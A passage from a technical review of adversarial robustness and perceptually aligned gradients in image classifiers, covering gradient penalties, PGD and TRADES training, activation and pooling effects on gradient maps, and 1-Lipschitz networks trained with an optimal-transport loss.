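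Helland and VanHoudnos based the ranking on their own inspection of images from one seed and one architecture. The contrast between ordinary and PGD training agrees with many other experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to the seed. The order of FGSM, PGD and TRADES is much less certain and could change with another seed or with more than 15 epochs of training.

The images also reflect incidental features of the training data. Helland and VanHoudnos noticed that images made for the "horse" class often included a rider, and found riders in about 20% of the training photographs of horses. They raised this as a privacy concern, since someone with the network's weights could learn about the photographs without seeing them.

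### Whether smoothness needs a well-placed boundary

Helland and VanHoudnos use "oriented", meaning that a boundary is well placed, in two senses. In their theory, minimising the ordinary loss orients the boundary, so every normally trained network has an oriented boundary. Yet in their experiment, they describe the ordinary network as neither smooth nor oriented. If the term is used in the first sense, their conclusion is that smoothness is enough as long as the network can still tell the classes apart.

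A formula from Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, helps to explain why the two ingredients work together. If the network assigns image $x$ to class $i$, the L2 distance to the nearest decision boundary is approximately

$$\tilde\rho(x) = \min_{j \ne i} \frac{z_i(x) - z_j(x)}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x) - \nabla_x z_j(x)\|_2}.$$

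An image's distance from the decision boundary is roughly the gap between class scores divided by the slope of that gap. Minimising the loss widens the gap, and a gradient or Jacobian penalty reduces the slope. Reducing the slope alone need not move the boundary or change the direction of the gradients. For example, dividing every class score by 100 makes the network 100 times smoother but changes neither. Training has to move the boundary away from the images only when it must keep the gap wide and the slope gentle at the same time, which generally changes the direction of the gradients. This supports the claim that smoothness and the ordinary loss have to act together, but it doesn't explain why people should see a dog in the new gradients.

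The distilled network classifies well and is supposed to be smooth, yet its images were mostly unrecognisable. It is only an apparent counterexample, because distillation smooths only the softened probabilities. A score gap of 300 is scaled down to 3 at temperature 100, but remains 300 at the normal temperature of 1. The probability of the wrong class is then about $e^{-300}$, or $10^{-130}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. The loss gradient also vanishes, although the class scores may be very steep.

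Two other experiments showed signs of this. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that FGSM attacks on distilled networks often left images unchanged because the loss gradient had vanished. For classes the network had not predicted, the gradients were many orders of magnitude larger than in any other network they tested. In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) distilled a network at temperature 100. It seemed robust when they attacked it at temperature 1 but was fragile when they attacked it at 100.

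A nearly certain network has almost flat probabilities however steep its class scores are, so limiting the slope of the probabilities does not limit the slope of the scores, although Helland and VanHoudnos state that it does. The distilled network therefore provides little evidence about the effect of smoothness alone.

The heavily weighted TRADES network, which labelled every image "ship", is a clearer case of a network that is smooth but doesn't classify. Zhang and colleagues had described this limit for two classes, showing that when the robustness term dominates, the best classifier gives the same answer for every input. In their example, the label alternates so often along a line that an attacker can make the perfect classifier wrong at every point, while a constant classifier is wrong half the time with or without an attack.

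A rough calculation shows why a weight of 10,000 has this effect. A network that gives all ten classes the same probability has an ordinary loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ and a TRADES penalty of zero. Learning to classify can reduce the ordinary loss by at most 2.3, so at a weight of 10,000 it lowers the total loss only if attacks change the predictions by an average divergence of less than 0.00023. The resulting uniform network never changes its answer under attack, but it is correct on only 10% of the balanced CIFAR-10 test set.

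Other heavy penalties have led to similar failures. When Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the gradient too strongly, the gradients of all the log-probabilities tended to become equal, and equal gradients must be zero because the probabilities add up to one. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on 1,000 MNIST digits with PGD, weight decay and a Jacobian penalty. At large penalty weights, the Jacobian went to zero and accuracy fell sharply.

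These collapsed networks show that smoothness alone is not enough, but they are a weak test because, under any theory, a network that has learned nothing about ships or dogs could not produce images of them. A stronger test would compare networks that are equally smooth and accurate but have decision boundaries in different places. Helland and VanHoudnos had no such pair.

The TRADES network with weight 6 is harder to reconcile with a simple link between smoothness and recognisable images. It was the most robust network Helland and VanHoudnos tested, yet its images were less recognisable than those from FGSM and PGD training. They suggest that its weight may need more careful tuning. Srinivas and colleagues found that alignment with the diffusion score peaks and then falls as training gets stronger, so a weight of 6 might already be past the peak. Neither explanation has direct support, because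 Helland and VanHoudnos tested no weights below 6 or between 6 and 10,000.

### What people saw in images from penalised networks

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested a gradient penalty with only 11 human judges and only on images of digits. They altered images from MNIST and SVHN until small convolutional networks classified them as a chosen wrong digit, then asked people which digit each image most plausibly showed. The table gives the share of images for which people chose the wrong digit the network predicted.

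| Training method | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 40.0% |
| Distillation | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 46.3% |

The penalised networks did best on both datasets, but only narrowly on SVHN. On a looser measure, which also accepted the wrong digit as a second choice and counted images that people could not read as any digit, the difference from ordinary training had p-values of 0.07 and 0.08. The attacks also differed between the two datasets, so the high SVHN figure for ordinary training may be due as much to the attack as to the digits.

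The study did not include adversarially trained networks. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared penalised networks with these only by looking at gradient maps, and found the maps from penalised networks much clearer. Helland and VanHoudnos found the opposite with large-perturbation images. Differences in the adversarial training may explain the disagreement. Ross and Doshi-Velez trained on a mixture of clean images and single-step FGSM attacks. The resulting gradients were about as large as those of an ordinary network, so this training had apparently done little to smooth the network. Helland and VanHoudnos added random starting points and early stopping to FGSM training, which gave robustness close to that of PGD training.

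### Penalising the whole Jacobian

Hoffman and colleagues penalised the squared derivatives of all class scores, summed over classes and pixels. Computing this sum exactly takes one backward pass through the network per class. They estimated it from a single pass by choosing a random direction $v$ of length 1 in the space of class scores:

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[\|\nabla_x (v \cdot z(x))\|_2^2\big],$$

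where $C$ is the number of classes. One random direction per image gave nearly the same results as the exact sum. Helland and VanHoudnos adapted this algorithm for their Fisher penalty.

On CIFAR-10, Hoffman and colleagues' Jacobian penalty reduced the average size of a small network's Jacobian from 115.1 to 4.0, while accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. A network can therefore become much smoother with little loss of accuracy. The penalty also improved resistance to attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues did not examine whether the gradients looked like anything recognizable or could be used to generate images.

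That would be a useful experiment, because their penalty is harder to evade than the Fisher penalty. With two classes, the Fisher sum equals

$$f_1(1-f_1)\,\|\nabla_x(z_1 - z_2)\|_2^2.$$

When the score gap is 10, the factor $f_1(1-f_1)$ is only 0.000045. A network can therefore reduce the Fisher penalty by becoming very confident on its training images, without making its class scores less steep. A penalty on the class scores themselves prevents this.

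### When the gradient resembles the image

Etmann and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of how closely a gradient matches the image:

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla_x z_i(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x)\|_2}.$$

For a two-pixel image $(3, 4)$, a gradient along the first pixel gives $\alpha = 3$, and a gradient proportional to the image gives $\alpha = 5$, the highest possible value. Shrinking the gradient does not change $\alpha$, so a penalty can raise $\alpha$ only by changing the gradient's direction.

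For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, $\alpha$ is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so more robustness necessarily means more alignment in this sense. Etmann and colleagues tested how far this holds for neural networks by training them on MNIST and ImageNet with gradient penalties of many strengths.

On both datasets, networks with a greater median distance to the decision boundary tended to have higher median alignment, though on MNIST alignment eventually levelled off. Across individual images, alignment and distance were closely correlated on MNIST but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet, so an ImageNet image's distance from the boundary did not help to predict its alignment.

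Etmann and colleagues traced the difference to how linear the networks were. In a network built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, each class score splits into two parts:

$$z_i(x) = x \cdot \nabla_x z_i(x) + \beta_i(x),$$

where $\beta_i$ comes from the network's bias terms and stays constant in a small region around the image. If the bias parts cancel in the score gap between the two nearest classes, the approximate distance $\tilde\rho$ again equals an alignment, computed from the difference between the two gradients. On ImageNet, the linear part rose from about 40% of the typical score gap to nearly 100% as the networks became more robust. On MNIST it started near 100%, then fell below half at about the point where alignment levelled off. Etmann and colleagues used only one kind of penalty and only L2 distances, so other training methods may behave differently.

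A more important limitation here is that their measure compares the gradient with the image, not with a target class. Etmann and colleagues point out that the measure also depends on how pixel values are encoded. On MNIST, for example, black background pixels have the value zero and add nothing to the product $x \cdot \nabla_x z_i$, even if the absence of ink there identifies the digit.

A theorem by Walker and colleagues gives an extreme case of such a match. It describes the classifier that minimises the loss when the size of its Jacobian and constant terms at each training image may not exceed a fixed limit. If training can adjust the loss on each image independently of the others, every row of this classifier's Jacobian at an image is a multiple of that image. With cross-entropy loss and ten classes, the gradient of the true class score is $3\gamma x$ and that of every other class score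 is $-\gamma x/3$, for some positive number $\gamma$.

Gradient maps from such a classifier would be perfect copies of the photograph, and $\alpha$ would be at its maximum. But for a photograph of a frog, the gradients for "cat" and "truck" would be identical, and following either would at first only make the frog fade, so the classifier would pass a highlighting test but could not generate anything.

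Real networks are only partly like this. When Walker and colleagues trained a fully connected network on 2,000 MNIST digits, the match between Jacobian and image weakened as they applied stronger shifts, rotations and noise to the training images. Helland and VanHoudnos started from noise, so the gradients that produced the tyres and antlers in their images must contain information the network learned from many photographs of the same class, not just a copy of the input.

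## Activation functions, pooling and transformers on ImageNet

On CIFAR-10, Helland and VanHoudnos got weaker class features from gradient penalties than from PGD training. On ImageNet, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues applied a gradient penalty to a transformer with smooth activation functions and came much closer to matching adversarial training, both in robustness and in how the gradients looked. A network's gradients therefore depend on its architecture as well as its training method.

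### A gradient penalty on a transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It then mixes the tokens repeatedly through attention, a weighted average whose weights depend on the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches from stage to stage. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for another 100 epochs, without any attacks, to minimise

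$$0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1 .$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 4/255. They divide pixel values by $\sigma = 0.225$ before passing them to the network, so a pixel change of 4/255 becomes a change of 0.07 in the network's input. With equal weights on the two terms, this objective would be the first-order approximation to training against L-infinity attacks of size 4/255. The weights of 0.8 and 1.2 make the penalty 1.5 times as heavy relative to the other term.

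They measured robustness with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and compared the network with one trained against three-step PGD from the same kind of starting point.

| Training of Swin-B | Clean accuracy | Attack at 1/255 | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
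| PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalty gave about 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training at 4/255, in 63% of the computing time per batch. Two checks provide evidence against gradient masking, which is a concern for a method that shrinks gradients. The first is AutoAttack, which includes an attack that uses no gradients. In the second, perturbations made on the PGD-trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54% for perturbations made on the penalised network itself. If the penalised network's gradients were useless to an attacker, the perturbations made with them would be expected to do less harm than those from the PGD-trained network.

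The remaining gap probably exists because the penalty limits the gradient's size only at the training images. The two robust networks have gradients of similar size there, but the penalised network's gradient grows faster in the direction of an attack.

### What an edge correlation measures

To measure alignment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared the class-score gradient at each pixel with the strength of the image's edges there. They took the gradient's largest absolute value across the three colour channels, and computed edge strength by squaring and adding the horizontal and vertical changes in brightness. The correlation between the logarithms of these two quantities, averaged over 10,000 images, was −0.45 after ordinary training and +0.56 after either kind of robust training. The correlations were nearly the same for loss gradients.

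An ordinary Swin-B therefore tends to have its strongest gradients in flat parts of the image, whereas both robust networks have them at edges. This is good evidence that a penalty can produce highlighting on ImageNet without attacks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did not make large-perturbation images, so they did not test generation.

The edge correlation is a narrow test, even of highlighting. A value of 0.56 means that edge strength accounts for about a third of the variation in gradient strength (on the logarithmic scale). Background edges count as much as the object's edges, which Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues think makes the robust networks look worse than they are. It could also make a network that traces every edge in the scene look better than it is. Edge-like maps do not require training, either. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) applied several explanation methods to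 a single convolution with random weights, and some of the resulting maps looked like the output of an edge detector.

Edges are a more informative sign of robustness. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) scored 38 mostly adversarially trained models by how well the edges of the loss gradient matched those of the image. With only ten images per model, the score ranked about 84% of model pairs in the same order as a PGD attack did. Agreement fell to 62% when they shuffled the positions of the gradient's entries, compared with 50% for guessing. There were clear exceptions, such as a robust ViT-L/14 that ranked first of seven under PGD but usually fifth by the edge score. The researchers did not have anyone judge whether the higher-scoring gradients were more recognisable.

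### Training only the direction of the gradient

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues then asked whether concentrating the gradient on edges could itself make a network robust. For each training image, they drew a class $t$ at random, favouring classes the network considered likely, and trained the network to increase

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x z_t,\; e(x)\big),$$

where $e(x)$ is the map of edge strength. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so the term does not directly reward a smaller gradient. The resulting Swin-B reached 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 62% of what PGD training achieved.

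Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues consider this significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result is striking, particularly because earlier work on matching gradients to images of a class had brought only small gains on TinyImageNet. But the target here is an edge map, the same for every class, and training may also have shrunk the gradients. The experiment supports a causal role only for a smooth, edge-following gradient.

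A network can also satisfy the objective by adding the same edge-sensitive function to every class score. This turns all the class-score gradients towards the edges but changes neither the predictions nor the loss gradient. In the edge-trained network, the class-score gradient had a correlation of 0.61 with edges but the loss gradient only 0.39, below the 0.57 of the other robust networks. Some of the apparent alignment may therefore come from such a shared function, though the network's 35% robust accuracy shows that not all of it does.

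Two variants of the objective failed. Training the loss gradient to match the edges made no progress in 27 epochs. Training the absolute values of the class-score gradient instead did converge, and the gradients resembled the image, but their signs flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. An edge correlation based on absolute values cannot detect this failure.

### Why a derivative penalty needs smooth activations

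An activation function is the nonlinear function that a network applies to each unit's input. The slope of ReLU, the traditional choice, jumps from 0 to 1 where its input turns positive. GELU and SiLU have a similar shape, but their slopes change gradually. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes such smooth functions as the norm in modern architectures.

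To isolate the effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a trained ResNet-50 and replaced its ReLUs with GELU or SiLU. This destroyed its accuracy, so they retrained it for three epochs, and also trained the ReLU version for three more epochs. They then trained copies of each network for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty or with PGD.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack at 4/255 | PGD: clean | PGD: AutoAttack at 4/255 |
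|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

A network with one hidden unit shows what goes wrong with ReLU. Let $f(x) = v\,\varphi(wx+b)$, where $\varphi$ is the activation function. Its input gradient, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to the weight $b$, are

$$f'(x) = v\,w\,\varphi'(wx+b), \qquad \frac{\partial f'(x)}{\partial b} = v\,w\,\varphi''(wx+b).$$

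Training with a gradient penalty requires the second expression, which for ReLU is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it is undefined. Take $w=2$, $v=3$ and $b=-1$. At a training point $x=0.4$, the unit's input is −0.2, so a ReLU unit is off and the penalty is zero, even though the slope is 6 at $x=0.6$, where the unit is on. With GELU, the slope at $x=0.4$ is about 2, and its derivative with respect to $b$ is positive, so lowering $b$ would reduce it.

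When a ReLU unit is on, training can reduce its slope only by shrinking $v$ or $w$, which also weakens the unit's contribution to classification. That may be why the penalised ReLU network lost most of its clean accuracy. PGD training avoids the problem because it needs only first derivatives and evaluates the loss at perturbed images, where units that were off at the original image may have switched on.

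Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that the penalty worked only with an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate, so earlier failures may have had more than one cause. Still, ReLU, which a standard ResNet-18 uses, is plausibly part of why penalties lagged behind PGD on CIFAR-10.

The table reports robustness, not alignment. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients themselves, in networks without adversarial training. They split each gradient map into spatial frequencies, from broad shades to pixel-by-pixel speckle, and calculated the power-weighted average frequency. A higher value means a grainier map.

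They replaced ReLU with the smooth function

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big),$$

which approaches ReLU as $\beta$ grows. In a plain convolutional network on Imagenette, the average frequency fell from 0.390 with ReLU to 0.202 at $\beta = 0.9$ (in units that matter only for comparison). Averaging the ReLU network's gradients over noise, as in SmoothGrad, lowered it only to 0.286.

To compare networks of similar accuracy, they stopped training at 60%. When they continued training, the smoother networks, which had cleaner maps, ended up less accurate. *GmNet* (2025) offers a possible reason. In its experiments, a network with ReLU6, a capped version of ReLU, learned more from the high-frequency content of images than one with GELU. Some of the graininess of a ReLU network's gradient may therefore reflect fine detail that the network uses.

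Mehrpanah and colleagues also found that batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using statistics from the training batch, made the gradients considerably grainier, while depth had little effect. Training on noisy images made almost no difference either, although Smilkov and colleagues had found that it gave cleaner maps. In a vision transformer, the effect of the activation function disappeared or reversed, with 0.239 for ReLU and 0.248 for GELU. Smooth activations therefore help a gradient penalty work, but they do not guarantee smooth gradients in every architecture.

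### Checkerboards from pooling and striding

Convolutional networks shrink the image as they process it. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, and a strided convolution applies its filter only at every second position or so. Both operations spread the signal unevenly in the backward pass, which computes the gradient.

Suppose that a 2-by-2 block feeds one output whose gradient is 1. Max-pooling and average-pooling pass back, respectively,

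$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.25\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}.$$

The 1 marks the largest value in each block, so its position can differ between neighbouring blocks. This scatters the gradient into isolated entries, even if the gradient at the next layer was smooth.

Striding produces a more regular pattern. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16-by-16 image and a filter with the entries 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of 2, each pixel is multiplied by only one entry of the filter, so the gradient of the summed output is −1 at one pixel in four and 1 at the others, which forms a grid. With a stride of 1, every pixel away from the border would be multiplied by all four entries in turn and have the same gradient, 2. The extreme case is a one-pixel filter with a stride of 2, which ResNet-50 contains. *Model Stitching and Visualization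 How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) points out that such a layer passes gradient to only a quarter of its input positions.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) traced these checkerboard patterns through a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They computed the gradient at every layer and measured how quickly its power declined from low to high spatial frequencies. High-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable in between. An untrained ResNet-50 had a similar profile, so the jumps do not depend on training. When they replaced max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling, the checkerboards faded and high-frequency power fell markedly, though some remained.

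VGG16, an older and simpler convolutional network, behaved similarly. Max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than with a stride of 2, and a stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2. In VGG16, the trained network's convolutions smoothed the gradient somewhat between pooling layers.

Muzellec and colleagues also argued that the high frequencies are mostly uninformative. They removed these frequencies from the gradient and used the rest to predict how small changes to the image affect the output. This worked almost as well as using the full gradient, and much better than using a gradient of zeros. Filtering also raised the score of ResNet-50's gradient map from 0.18 to 0.28 in a test that deletes or inserts pixels in order of importance.

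This makes filtering useful for explaining a prediction, but like SmoothGrad, it changes only the map and leaves the network as vulnerable as before. If $h$ is the high-frequency part of the gradient, a small perturbation of L2 length $\epsilon$ in the direction of $h$ still changes the output by about $\epsilon\|h\|_2$. Perturbations that avoid this direction will not reveal the sensitivity, but an attacker can search for it.

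### Gradients of vision transformers

A standard vision transformer has no max-pooling, and Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped it less. Its gradients are also not especially grainy, with Mehrpanah and colleagues measuring an average gradient frequency of 0.222 for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, compared with 0.263 for a ResNet-50.

Transformers have a grid of their own, however. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and multiplies each by the same weight matrix $E$. By the chain rule, the gradient for the pixels of patch $p$ is

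$$E^\top g_p,$$

where $g_p$ is the gradient for that patch's token. Every patch of the gradient map is therefore a mixture of the same basic patterns, and nothing forces the mixtures in two neighbouring patches to match at their shared border.

Attention adds a different kind of noise, which Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, separated from the rest. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)X + B$, where $B$ is constant and $L(X)$ is a linear operation that itself depends on the input. In attention, $L(X)$ contains the weights with which the layer mixes the tokens. The derivative then has two parts:

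$$D_XF = L(X) + \big(D_XL(X)(\cdot)\big)X.$$

The first part is the operation the layer applies to this input, and the second describes how that operation would change if the input changed.

The second part can dominate even when the operation is nearly constant. In one dimension, let $f(x) = a(x)\,x$ with $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$. The factor $a(x)$ never leaves the range from 0.99 to 1.01, but

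$$f'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x = a(x) + 10x\cos(1000x),$$

and near $x=1$ the second term swings between about −10 and 10.

When Wróbel and colleagues dropped the second part from the gradients of ordinary vision transformers, the maps still showed a grid caused by the patches and the attention. They reduced the grid by averaging the maps over slightly rotated copies of the image, and then over noise. On a test of whether a map's strongest point falls on the object, the resulting maps for ViT-B/16 scored 60%, compared with 33% for the gradient multiplied by the image. The result is a good explanation map, but it is no longer an input gradient because it leaves out the sensitivity to small changes that an attacker exploits.

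Wróbel and colleagues tested two B-cos transformers, whose modified layers make the network's own weights usable as an explanation. One also had a few convolutional layers in front of the transformer, which might soften the patch grid. It scored 88% on the built-in explanation, against 80% for the other. For the gradient multiplied by the image, both scored about 55%, so the extra layers did not improve the gradient on this test.

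### Robust transformers and robust convolutional networks

Some transformers still have patchy gradients after adversarial training. Wang and colleagues visualized the gradients of robust networks from several families and saw continuous patterns in the convolutional networks ResNet and ConvNeXt and in the transformer Swin. The gradients of two other transformers, ViT and XCiT, were fragmented and patchy. Weaker robustness does not explain the difference, because the three XCiT networks kept 42% to 48% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 29% and 38% for the two adversarially trained ResNets in the same group.

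Swin's place among the convolutional networks suggests that local, gradual processing matters, not the presence of attention. Swin starts from patches of 4 by 4 pixels and combines information from neighboring patches first. Wang and colleagues also report that their edge score ranked robustness less reliably within the ViT and XCiT families, but most families had only two or three members, which leaves one to three pairs to rank in each.

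Two other comparisons point in a similar direction but are not conclusive. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) measured more relative variation in the input gradients of a ViT-B/16 (0.345) than in those of a ResNet-18 (0.247) or a DenseNet-121 (0.268). This is compatible with the low average frequency that Mehrpanah and colleagues found, since a gradient can be coarse-grained and still unstable. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compared how well the internal features of robust image encoders, rather than their gradients, reproduce human judgments of similarity. A ConvNeXt-B beat two transformers of similar size on one dataset, but on another it matched them on clean images and did slightly worse under attack.

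Models compared across architecture families also tend to differ in how they were trained. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), for example, the robust ResNet-101 had a shorter training schedule and weaker data augmentation than the robust ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, so a difference between their images or gradients could come from the architecture or the training.

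### Separating architecture from training

Nobody has measured what share of gradient noise each of the two causes produces. Muzellec and colleagues measured the gradient's spatial frequencies in ordinary and untrained networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured a different feature of the gradient, edge correlations, in ordinary and robust versions of a single architecture.

Regular patterns in the gradient come from the architecture. Checkerboards appear in networks with random weights and shrink when average-pooling replaces max-pooling and striding. In transformers, patch patterns follow the grid used to divide the image. Activation functions and batch normalisation change how grainy the gradient is, at least in convolutional networks.

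Whether the gradient follows the objects in the image depends mainly on training. Swin-B has smooth activations and no max-pooling, yet after ordinary training its gradients looked like noise and were weakest at the edges. Robust training reversed the correlation between gradient strength and edges without changing the architecture. It also cut the average L1 norm of the loss gradient from 3,892 to 37. The curvature of the loss relative to its slope, which indicates how abruptly the gradient changes between nearby images, fell from around 10,000 to about 2.

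ResNet-50 is the opposite case, and it supports the same conclusion. Its ReLUs, batch normalisation, max-pooling and strided convolutions should all make its gradients noisier. Yet Santurkar and colleagues generated images using class features from adversarially trained ResNet-50s, and such features led people in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments to see a different animal.

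## Networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound

A gradient penalty limits a network's slope only at the training images, but an architecture can limit it everywhere. If a score $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, then

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

for every pair of images, including images unlike any in the training set. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, built networks with $L = 1$ and trained them with a loss from optimal transport theory. The gradients highlighted relevant parts of the image, and on some datasets following them changed the image into another class.

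### Bounding the slope layer by layer

The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is at most the product of the layers' constants. Three layers with constants 2, 3 and 0.5 have a combined constant of at most 3, and any number of layers with constant 1 have a combined constant of at most 1. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Dividing the matrix by this value makes the layer 1-Lipschitz.

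Making every layer 1-Lipschitz guarantees the bound but can leave the network nearly flat. In the backward pass, each layer can shorten the gradient but never lengthen it, so small losses add up over many layers. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved that a network of such layers with ReLU activations can keep its gradient at length 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear.

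They replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts its inputs within small groups. With groups of two, $(3, -1)$ becomes $(-1, 3)$. Sorting only reorders the entries, so it doesn't change the gradient's length. They also used Björck orthonormalization, an iterative procedure that brings all of a matrix's singular values to 1, not just the largest.

Convolutions are harder to bound because a filter uses each pixel several times. In *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020) corrected for this using the average number of times a pixel is used. They acknowledge that this does not give a strict upper bound, so the guarantees for their convolutional networks are only approximate.

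### From a margin to a certified radius

In a two-class network, the sign of a single score can give the class. If $L = 1$ and $f(x) = 0.8$, no perturbation with an L2 length below 0.8 can bring the score to zero, so none can change the prediction. For several classes, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give a radius based on the margin between the two highest scores, $z_1$ and $z_2$:

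$$r = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

With scores of 1.9 and 0.5 and $L = 1$, the margin is 1.4 and the radius is 0.99. This formula applies when $L$ bounds the whole list of scores. Serrurier and colleagues bound each class score separately, so both scores can move by the full length of the perturbation and the radius is half the margin, 0.7. Computing either radius takes one pass through the network. Randomized smoothing needs passes on many noisy copies of the input, and its certificate holds only with high probability.

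A penalty gives no such radius, because the slope may be much steeper a short distance from the photograph. The path to a large-perturbation image also soon leaves the region that a penalty controls. A global bound still holds there, but it limits only the gradient's length, not its direction.

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) note in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing any ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz. If that constant is 10,000, a margin of 20 shrinks to 0.002 and the certified radius is 0.0014. Rescaling doesn't change the decision boundary or the gradients' directions, so a Lipschitz bound cannot produce aligned gradients by itself. Training also has to make the margins large under the bound.

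### A loss from optimal transport

An optimal transport plan moves one set of points onto another with the smallest average distance. Suppose that images have only two pixels, that class A contains $(0,0)$ and $(0,3)$, and that class B contains $(4,0)$ and $(4,3)$. Each point of A moves a distance of 4 if it goes straight across, and 5 if it goes to the other point of B. The straight pairing is therefore the optimal transport plan, and its average distance, 4, is the Wasserstein distance between the classes.

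A second problem, called the dual, gives the same number:

$$W = \max_{f \text{ is 1-Lipschitz}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \in A}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \in B}[f(x)].$$

Here $f(x) = 2 - x_1$ is a solution, with a score of 2 on class A and −2 on class B. No 1-Lipschitz function can do better, because the partners are only 4 apart. The gradient $(-1, 0)$ is zero for the second pixel, which takes the same values in both classes. Moving against the gradient from $(0,3)$ reaches the decision boundary at $(2,3)$ and then the partner at $(4,3)$.

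Maximising this difference alone can give a poor classifier, because the averages can be far apart while many individual images have the wrong sign. In 2020, Serrurier and colleagues therefore added a hinge term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{B}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{A}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; m - y f(x))\big],$$

where $y$ is $+1$ for class A and $-1$ for class B. The hinge term penalises every image whose score is not at least $m$ on the correct side. The other two terms keep rewarding larger scores, even on images that the network already classifies with confidence. The combination is called the hKR loss, after the hinge and the mathematicians Kantorovich and Rubinstein.

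### What the transport theorem proves

The theorem concerns the function $f^*$ that minimises this loss among all 1-Lipschitz functions. Let $x$ be an image in class A and $x'$ its partner in the transport plan for this loss, which can give extra weight to close pairs. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, almost surely,

$$x' = x - \|x - x'\|_2\,\nabla f^*(x).$$

The score must fall by exactly $\|x - x'\|_2$ between the two partners. Since its slope cannot exceed 1, it must fall at rate 1 along the whole line joining them, so that line is the direction of steepest descent.

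If the classes do not overlap and $m$ is small enough, the nearest adversarial example lies on the same line, at

$$x - f^*(x)\,\nabla f^*(x).$$

Moving this far brings the score to zero, and the Lipschitz bound means no point on the boundary is closer. The paper's condition is $m < 2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ here is the smallest distance between images of different classes. This is probably a mistake, because a 1-Lipschitz function can give two images scores of $m$ and $-m$ only if they are at least $2m$ apart, and the 2020 theorem behind this result covers margins only up to $\epsilon/2$.

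Following the gradient thus leads through the adversarial example to an image of the other class. This follows only from the transport half of the theorem. Béthune and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, a 1-Lipschitz function with a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere can reproduce any two-class classifier's predictions. One such function is the signed distance to the classifier's decision boundary. Its gradient also leads to the nearest adversarial example, but if the boundary comes from an ordinary network, that example will look like the original image with a little noise.

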